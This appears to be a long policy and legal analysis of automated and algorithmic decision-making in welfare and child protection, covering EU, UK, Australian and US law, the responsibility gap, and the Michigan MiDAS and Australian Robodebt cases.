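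Hospital records provide a measure of harm that comes from doctors rather than the agency. The AFST's developers used them to show that high scores are associated with more injuries, but a score can predict injuries without improving caseworkers' decisions. To test whether it improves them, researchers need to compare children whose caseworkers had the score with similar children whose caseworkers did not, as Grimon and Mills did.

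The findings of their trial also depend on which outcome is measured. New reports to the agency fell by only 5%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. A researcher with only the agency's records would have found no clear benefit. Grimon and Mills argue that new reports are a poor measure of safety because they depend on who happens to see the child. Reports from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

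Hospital data also have gaps. Much neglect causes no injury, and an injured child appears in the records only if somebody takes her to a hospital. Doctors' suspicions may also be biased, as Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to overlook it when a child is White. A diagnosis of maltreatment is therefore a less independent measure than a record of a broken arm. An investigation can also lead to more hospital visits by uncovering an untreated condition, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after a family entered the trial. They found no significant change in children's overall use of hospitals, which makes it unlikely that families were avoiding doctors.

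Hospital records also don't show the harm a needless investigation does to a family, such as the fear of losing a child or the stigma of a visit. This gap mattered less in the Colorado trial because the number of investigations stayed about the same. If a county used a score to investigate many more families, hospital data would show any fall in injuries but omit most of the harm to families investigated needlessly.

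## When human involvement counts in law

Even if a risk score improves a caseworker's decisions, she may have too little say in a particular case for the law to treat the decision as hers. Under data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, the test is whether a person had real influence on the outcome. In Australian law, it mostly depends on which official a statute names as the decision-maker. In American constitutional law, who or what decided matters little, and the main question is how the person affected can challenge the result.

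### Article 22 and token involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The software doesn't have to learn from data, so Article 22 can cover a fixed rule that cancels a benefit as well as a statistical model.

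Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A welfare agency will normally rely on legal authorisation, so Article 22 seldom rules out automation in welfare altogether, but it requires legislators to authorise the automation and protect the people it affects. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

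Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an agency might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying a computed profile without influencing the result does not count. The Dutch grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal would probably have failed this test. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they don't specify how long a review should take or how often a genuine reviewer would disagree.

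### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a different arrangement, in which one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A woman could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

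In a credit-scoring case, the CJEU rejected the argument that agencies make when they call a score advisory. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. The CJEU held that where a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

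One of the CJEU's reasons was that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It added that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision.

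Under the SCHUFA judgment, a bank employee's involvement does not necessarily prevent a decision from being solely automated. If she nearly always follows the score, her behaviour is evidence that the score is the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that this depends on a factual finding about how banks use scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one organisation uses it and only as information when another does.

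### SyRI and the effect of a flag

A Dutch court had already ruled on software that only selected people for investigation. The software, System Risk Indication (SyRI), combined several public bodies' records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and produced risk reports on people who might be committing fraud. Officials then decided whether to investigate. The government argued that a report had no legal consequences of its own.

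On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court agreed that a SyRI report was not aimed at any legal effect, but found that it still significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned. The court did not decide whether SyRI met the exact definition in Article 22.

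The main problem was that the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people in the records could check how the software selected anyone. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But they found that this law did not strike a fair balance, even though an official became involved later in the process. The state did not appeal, so no higher Dutch court has reviewed the reasoning.

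### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates the people around a system more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people. An agency therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by arguing that a risk score only prepares a human decision.

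The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The researcher Ben Green has criticised oversight rules in general for expecting too much of the overseers. But the Act at least requires agencies to give these staff authority, which Australia's home-care assessors do not have.

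These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that are not built into products, including welfare systems, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendments as mostly changes to deadlines that leave the Act's risk-based approach intact.

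The GDPR has not been delayed. The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

The AI Act also leaves gaps that matter to caseworkers. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a formula that wrongly cuts someone's benefit may fall outside the Act but still be covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Commission guidelines from February 2025 suggest that some simple uses of regression are also excluded, which could lead to disputes about older risk scores. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention child-protection screening. The list does cover eligibility for public benefits and services, and a lawyer could argue that an investigation leads to such a service, but that argument is weak when the family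 did not ask for one.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This puts into statute much of what the EU regulators had said in guidelines. Ministers can make regulations stating that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement, but the Act itself does not list what the human involved must do.

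The UK reforms have changed the consequences of failing the test more than the test itself. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the general prohibition remains only for significant decisions based even partly on special-category data, such as health records. In other cases, an organisation may automate the whole decision if it provides safeguards. Pinsent Masons lists these as the chance to make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision.

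The change may be smaller than it looks for welfare agencies. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Decisions about disability benefits and child protection also depend heavily on health data, so the stricter rule will often apply. The agency will then usually need legal authority and a substantial public interest.

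Official advice on the new test is unfinished. Stevens & Bolton report that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. CMS's *UK data protection* says that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is still to come.

### Australian statutes that treat a computer as an official

Australian legislators have avoided the question of how much a person must do to make a decision. Since 2001, section 6A of the main social security administration act has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorises automated decisions. Only some of them contain safeguards.

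A deeming provision means the law treats a decision as an official's, even if no human saw the case. The person affected can then usually appeal as if an official had decided. The agency must still meet its other duties. The Attorney-General's Department notes that administrative law applies whether a human or a machine decides. For example, when the law required someone to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment, the agency could not lawfully skip that step just because it was authorised to use a computer.

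Where no such provision applies, an output may not be a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a man who owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered information into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest.

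All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had meant only to agree a payment date and leave the interest for later. Because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, the letter did not amount to a decision to cancel it.

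Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the older idea of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past" because programs increasingly decide without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Kerr argued that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned it. The majority's rule lets an agency escape the consequences of its carelessness, and the recipient cannot know what an official was thinking.

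The majority accepted that its statement of what a decision involves might not apply to every legal issue, so the case does not settle the status of all automated outputs. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, sees the case as raising doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

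Parliament can remove those doubts by allowing a program to do what *Pintarich* requires a mind to do. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for more than 770,000 people, tried to do this. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) write in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that the bill, as introduced in May, allowed programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and even form a "state of mind". They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. Under the bill, only the agency's chief executive could replace a program's result with a better one, and she could not delegate that power to staff.

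The government later added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The bill had become law by 20 August. Advance notice lets people prepare, but it does not require anyone with authority to review the program's decision before it affects the participant.

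Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a bill to create one (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support it and was consulting on its own proposals.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Courts treat a benefit as property if legislation entitles a person to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had been ending welfare payments without first giving recipients a chance to argue their case in person. The Supreme Court required the city to give timely notice with reasons and to hold a hearing before it stopped the payments. Recipients had to be able to present evidence and question opposing witnesses. The deciding official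 had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to state the reasons and evidence for the ruling.

The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it held that the government could stop disability benefits after a written procedure and offer a full hearing later. Courts now weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to cause a wrongful loss, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and how much those safeguards would burden the government. The Court looked at the risk of error across cases in general, so evidence about a model's error rate could matter.

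Neither case requires a human to make the first decision. Software may stop a payment if the person receives proper notice and a fair chance to contest it. But a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot find out why their benefits were cut. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that Idaho's formula for disabled people's Medicaid budgets violated due process because it relied on flawed data and participants had no effective way to challenge its results. The ruling against Arkansas's formula for care hours, by contrast, concerned only how the state had adopted it.

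### Three cases under four legal systems

Three invented cases show how far these rules differ. In the first, a caseworker at an employment office sees an advisory score before she grants or refuses a training course, and she follows the score 95% of the time. In the second, a benefits agency's model flags a claim, and an investigator examines it and is free to close the case. In the third, an assessor enters answers about a disabled woman's needs, software assigns a funding level, and the assessor must sign it.

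| Where the decision probably lies | Advisory score, usually followed | Flag, then investigation | Binding level, signed by an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In the score, if staff draw strongly on it | With the investigator, unless the flag itself causes serious harm | In the software |
| United Kingdom | With the caseworker, if she is meaningfully involved | With the investigator, with the same exception | In the software |
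| Australia | With the caseworker | With the official who acts on the findings | With the official whom the statute names |
| United States | With the agency | With the agency, once it cuts the benefit | With the agency |

**The advisory score.** The caseworker's 95% agreement with the score cannot prove that she "draws strongly" on it. That phrase is a claim about cause, and she might have made most of the same choices without the score, as Allegheny County's screeners seem to have done. A court would learn more from her instructions, the time she has for each case and what happens when she disagrees. If she were told to follow the result in most cases, as the Swedish employment service instructs its staff to do, that would count against calling the score advisory.

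It is also uncertain how far SCHUFA applies when one agency both calculates and uses the score. The CJEU was partly concerned that neither the credit agency nor the bank would have to explain the score, and a single agency can less easily refer the question to someone else. Even if SCHUFA does not apply, under the regulators' guidelines the final decision would still be automated if a caseworker merely applied the score. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

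Australia's Attorney-General's Department describes officials as still part of the process even when they sign off a computer's recommendation without significant analysis. Australian courts generally look for the final decision, so the automated step usually doesn't count as a separate one. The sign-off may still be unlawful. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that a system is unlawful if, in practice, it stops officials from exercising a discretion that the statute gives them. In the United States, a jobseeker may have no due process claim over a training course if the law leaves the course to the employment office's discretion.

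When a risk score flags a case for investigation, the decision normally still counts as human if the investigator can close the case. That changes if the flag itself delays a payment, as it could in the Dutch childcare benefit system, because the claimant then loses money before anyone has examined the file. The CJEU reads "decision" broadly, which makes it easier to argue that such a flag falls under Article 22. It is less clear whether the stress and intrusion of an investigation are enough without any loss of money. The SyRI court found a significant effect on private life but left the Article 22 question open.

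Australian law on reviewing decisions would usually not cover a risk flag, because the flag does not decide anything. The Attorney-General's Department has considered extending safeguards to "administrative action", a wider category that includes using a power to investigate. American law offers little protection at this stage. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that parents have no constitutional right to be free from child-abuse investigations. However, a benefits agency that stops payments because a claimant did not send documents must give the claimant notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

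**The binding level.** In Australia, the assessor's signature helps to make the result a valid decision, because under *Pintarich* an official who deliberately approves a level has at least reached a conclusion. In the EU and the UK, the signature does nothing to make the decision human if the assessor cannot change the level. An agency could argue that the assessor influenced the result by judging how to answer each question. That argument has some force when the answers require professional judgement, and SCHUFA does not settle it. But the test in the regulators' guidelines is whether the person can change the decision, and this assessor can change only the description of the woman.

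Brennan and colleagues make a similar point about a planned assessment tool for the disability scheme. Staff would not be able to change the funding amount it produced, but they could ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was not an automated system, since trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement "reduces automation only if the human has real power over the outcome".

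In its consultation papers, the government also described the needs assessment as an input to the decision to approve a plan, and so not open to review on its own. SCHUFA similarly argued that its score only prepared the bank's decision. If the final rules follow the consultation papers, the appeals tribunal could order another assessment but could not change the plan directly, even where the assessment had largely determined the funding.

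In the United States, the woman could demand reasons and a hearing if the new level reduced her existing support. The hearing officer could correct a false answer on the form. A hearing might not help if the formula itself were the problem, because the Constitution does not generally entitle individuals to a hearing on a rule that applies to everyone. She would have to challenge the formula in court, as the Idaho participants did, and show that it was too unreliable or too hard to contest.

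## Who is responsible for a wrong decision

"Responsible" has several meanings, so one person can legally make a decision while another is to blame for it. For example, an Australian assessor who signs a funding level helps make it a legally valid decision, but few people would say it was her fault if the level was wrong.

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly labels a claimant a cheat because a programmer misread the statute. The programmer is causally responsible, since the label would not exist without his mistake. But if the agency's lawyers had approved his reading, he may not deserve much blame. Moral responsibility, the kind that justifies blame, falls on people who acted wrongly when they knew enough and were free enough to act otherwise, such as a manager who heard the complaints and left the software running. Legal responsibility is a liability that a court can enforce, and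 the state may bear it even if no individual did anything wrong. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. If the head of the fraud unit is supposed to check the software's error rate every month, she has that duty before anything goes wrong.

### The responsibility gap

The claim that nobody is to blame for a computer's mistake has a well-known philosophical version. Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that the operator traditionally answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The operator has control because the manual describes what to expect from the machine.

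A machine that keeps learning disrupts this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's owner did not choose those settings. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would be unjust. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines, so it faces a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot fill.

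Applied to a risk score, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a wrong decision only if she had enough control over it and could have known what made it wrong.
2. The caseworker cannot inspect the score, so she cannot know when it is wrong.
3. The developer understands the model but does not decide the case.
4. The manager sees neither the inside of the model nor the case file.
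5. Nobody else was involved, so nobody is responsible.

Most people would accept that responsibility requires control and knowledge, but the argument depends on how much knowledge is enough. Matthias thinks statistical knowledge does not help, because knowing that 97% of elevators run well does not rule out an error in one of them. This is true, and it may excuse someone who could not have identified the faulty case. However, a manager who knows that most flags are false and still tells staff to treat every flag as proof can be responsible for the harm without knowing which flags are false.

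The claim about caseworkers is true only in some cases. The Allegheny screener knew that a jailed father had no contact with his child, so she had good reason to doubt the score even without seeing the model. If she had followed the score anyway, she would have shared the blame. A caseworker with no such information, or no power to change the result, has a much better excuse.

Developers make choices that affect thousands of cases, such as giving a household the score of its highest-scoring child, though they do not decide individual cases. Matthias holds that the programmer of a conventional program can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour, because people can find and correct each error. The responsibility gap he describes therefore does not cover rule-based systems. It also fits many risk scores poorly. The AFST's weights, for example, stay the same until the county changes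 them, unlike the elevator's settings. Rotterdam's model was harder to interpret, but testers still found its biases.

A manager who doesn't know how many errors a system makes could often have found out by asking how many of its findings staff later reverse. Welfare agencies employ caseworkers who could check results, although Matthias dismisses human checks on the ground that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to supervise it. If there are too few caseworkers, whoever decided to run the system without adequate checks can be responsible for setting up a system that nobody could monitor. Governments can also stop using these systems, as Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Illinois did.

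Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. Others worry that there are too many candidates for blame, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". Still, an agency can test a model carefully and train its staff, yet wrongly investigate a family. There may then be nobody to blame, but the state can still compensate the family. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

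### Many hands

Governments had a similar problem long before they used risk scores. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and chosen.

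In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused a whole benefits scandal, but somebody approved the rule that an unanswered letter counts as fraud. He also limits ignorance as an excuse. A senior official can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if it was of a common kind that any competent official would expect. Lost letters and out-of-date records are surely mistakes of that kind.

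Even so, the harm may be greater than the sum of the individual faults. Thompson therefore proposes appointing named overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, people will know whom to blame, however many others contributed to the failure. He admits that this means more people involved. It also works only if the overseers have real influence, since overseers whom everyone can ignore would only add to the number of people to blame.

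### How Michigan accused people of fraud

These questions also matter in practice, as a case in the US state of Michigan shows. In 2011 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency and private contractors began to develop the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal, the agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible. MiDAS was rule-based and used logic trees, which are chains of fixed questions and outcomes.

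Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched claimants' and employers' records for signs of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the person's mailbox on the benefits website, which people no longer claiming benefits had little reason to open. The logic tree produced a finding of fraud if she did not reply within ten days or if she gave certain multiple-choice answers. She then received a letter about the charge, and after a 30-day appeal period the agency began taking money from her wages and tax refunds.

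Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and failing to answer a message you haven't read is very poor evidence of that. The agency also misread people's earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week and hid eight weeks of earnings.

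Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a major problem with importing data into the $47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, the agency often accused people without the information it needed.

Someone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount received. A person who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest.

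Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had deliberately misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It finally looked at the information he had sent, found that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing, and in September 2015 declared its earlier decisions void.

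### What a human check added

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those from the previous two years. An early review covered about 22,000 automatic findings. Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017) reports that reviewers upheld only 1,462 of them, the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate. The final results, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), also cover cases that the software had opened and then referred to an investigator.

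| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these figures give an overall reversal rate of about 70%. An article in the Wisconsin Law Review overstates the problem by applying the 93% figure to all of the more than 60,000 findings, though a 70% rate is still serious. The table leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

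A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, which had an interest in saying so, most of these claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Even if that is true, the agency should have demanded only the overpayment, without the fourfold penalty.

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator had been involved, which suggests that staff prevented some false accusations. But the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, the cases with an investigator also involved contact with the claimant, and hearing from the accused person may explain much of the improvement.

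The most common problem the investigators missed was a reliance on averaged wages. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, or about a third of all the cases reviewed, the original finding had relied on averaged wages.

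An investigator who had learned to average wages could check a file carefully and still confirm a false accusation. The practice ended because the US Department of Labor disallowed it. Some of the reversed findings may have been correct, because reviewers dropped these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers did not. But the agency had accused people of fraud without that breakdown.

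In January 2017 a federal judge ordered Michigan to stop collecting money from the accused until staff had reviewed each case and upheld the finding (Associated Press, 2017). Human review was a sensible remedy for people whose cases no human had seen, but if an investigator had already relied on averaging, a second review could help only because the rule had changed.

### Who paid in Michigan

At first, the people accused of fraud bore the financial loss. In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. Bauserman had already got his money back, but a refund does not compensate people for the months they went without the money. He and others sued the state for damages, arguing that it had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

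In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state of Michigan argued that its constitution did not let the claimants seek damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by four votes to three. The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. It also held that the state must answer for its agents' actions even when they were not following an official policy. The main dissent argued that only the legislature may create such a right to damages.

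This approach avoids much of the problem of many hands, because a claimant does not have to work out whether a programmer, a manager or an investigator was most at fault. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, for which the claimants had waited nearly nine years (University of Michigan, 2024). Both the refunds and the settlement came from public money, so taxpayers paid for decisions they had not made.

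Individual officials faced milder consequences. In January 2017 the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, was moved to "special projects". Michelle Beebe, who took over the agency later that year, said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit". Her approach may have encouraged staff to speak openly, but Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for a similar policy. He argues that if investigators don't establish who failed to do what, reformers cannot tell which jobs need to change.

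A separate federal lawsuit named several officials and the companies involved, including FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, which had key roles in developing and introducing MiDAS, according to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. In 2019 an appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against the officials. They could not claim immunity at that stage because the right to a hearing before losing property was already clearly established, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The court was still ruling on parts of the case in 2023.

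The companies later asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to dismiss the claims against them. They argued that MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself, and that the harm could not fairly be traced to the companies. Under this argument, an employee's brief involvement in a case could help protect the supplier, even if the employee changed nothing.

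The supplier quoted in the Wisconsin Law Review said the system had worked as the state intended, and that officials suggested turning it off only after newspapers took up the story. If that is right, the agency deserves most of the blame, since it chose the policy and had the power to end it. But a company that programs a system to treat a missing reply as fraud can foresee what will happen to people who miss a message, even if it never sees a claimant's file. Making suppliers share the cost of such errors would give them a reason to object before the software goes into use. Suppliers would probably charge more, and agencies would still need to be liable, or they could avoid responsibility by paying a supplier to take it on.

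### The moral crumple zone

When people do blame someone, they may blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

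One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Elish accepts that operators can be at fault, but argues that blaming them can hide what other people did.

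There is less evidence that staff in public services are blamed for a system's results. The Australian health department came close when it suggested that bad home-care results came from assessors' entries, because the assessors could not change those results. MiDAS is a weaker example. In the 40,195 cases decided by software alone, there was no caseworker to blame, and the agency blamed the claimants. Later lawsuits targeted the state, senior officials and suppliers.

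### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments offer some support for Elish's concern. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. They described a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not say which member had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. This was true even when they had to imagine being that person. The difference seemed to arise because participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose.

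*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when a human and an AI system did the same thing. Participants considered a human who hacked bank accounts on an AI's instructions more blameworthy than an AI that did so on a human's instructions.

Neither experiment matches the position of a caseworker who must follow or override a score. American surveys from 2021 and 2022 came closer by describing a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In the first surveys, respondents blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had given advice than if the judge had decided alone, whether the judge had followed the advice or rejected it. In the later survey, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Following the algorithm therefore did not protect the judge from public blame, and rejecting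 it did not clearly increase that blame.

Following a human's advice may be a slightly better excuse than following an AI's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants thought people were less responsible for a decision when the advice came from a human, but did not punish them any less.

Studies of how people judge the agency itself disagree. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024) reports that 1,098 Chinese participants blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports that 2,483 participants in the Netherlands did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. The studies differed in both the country and the kind of wrong, and people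 may be less forgiving of discrimination than of an ordinary mistake.

These experiments measure what members of the public think after reading a short story, but a caseworker may care more about what her manager thinks. Allegheny's screeners worried about how many overrides the county would count against them.

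## Accountability: who must explain and who can correct

Allegheny's supervisors must give the county written reasons for an override, but when they report that a score looks wrong, they usually hear nothing back. The people who run the model do not seem to owe them an explanation.

In 2007 Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch student-grant agency, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be, for example, a manager, a court, a parliament or an ombudsman.

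Accountability can therefore fall on someone who is not to blame. A new minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake a contractor made before she took office. Conversely, a programmer who misread a statute is partly responsible for the harm even if nobody ever asks him about it. Transparency is also distinct from accountability, because an agency can publish its model's weights without having to answer outsiders' questions or change anything.

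An unclear division of work can break this relationship at any point. The forum may not know whom to question. The official who appears may be unable to explain the result, like the Australian delegate who can vouch for the answers on a home-care form but not for the funding level. The forum may then question the official only about her own small task and find that she did it properly, even though the decision was wrong. Either nobody will be penalised, or the penalty will fall on someone who could not have prevented the error.

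### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules to claim back benefits that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their wages. It began with trials in 2015 and ended in 2019. According to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The software compared the wages employers had reported to the tax office with the income a person had declared to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It could then calculate an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was higher than the declared income.

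Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. In each of those 13 fortnights she truthfully declares no income and receives A$550. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified rule), that income would entitle her to only A$100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 × 13, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

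The yearly total in this example is correct, and averaging it would have worked for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But the law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had no work. Michigan's agency made the same mistake when it averaged quarterly income over 13 weeks.

### Who had to prove the debt
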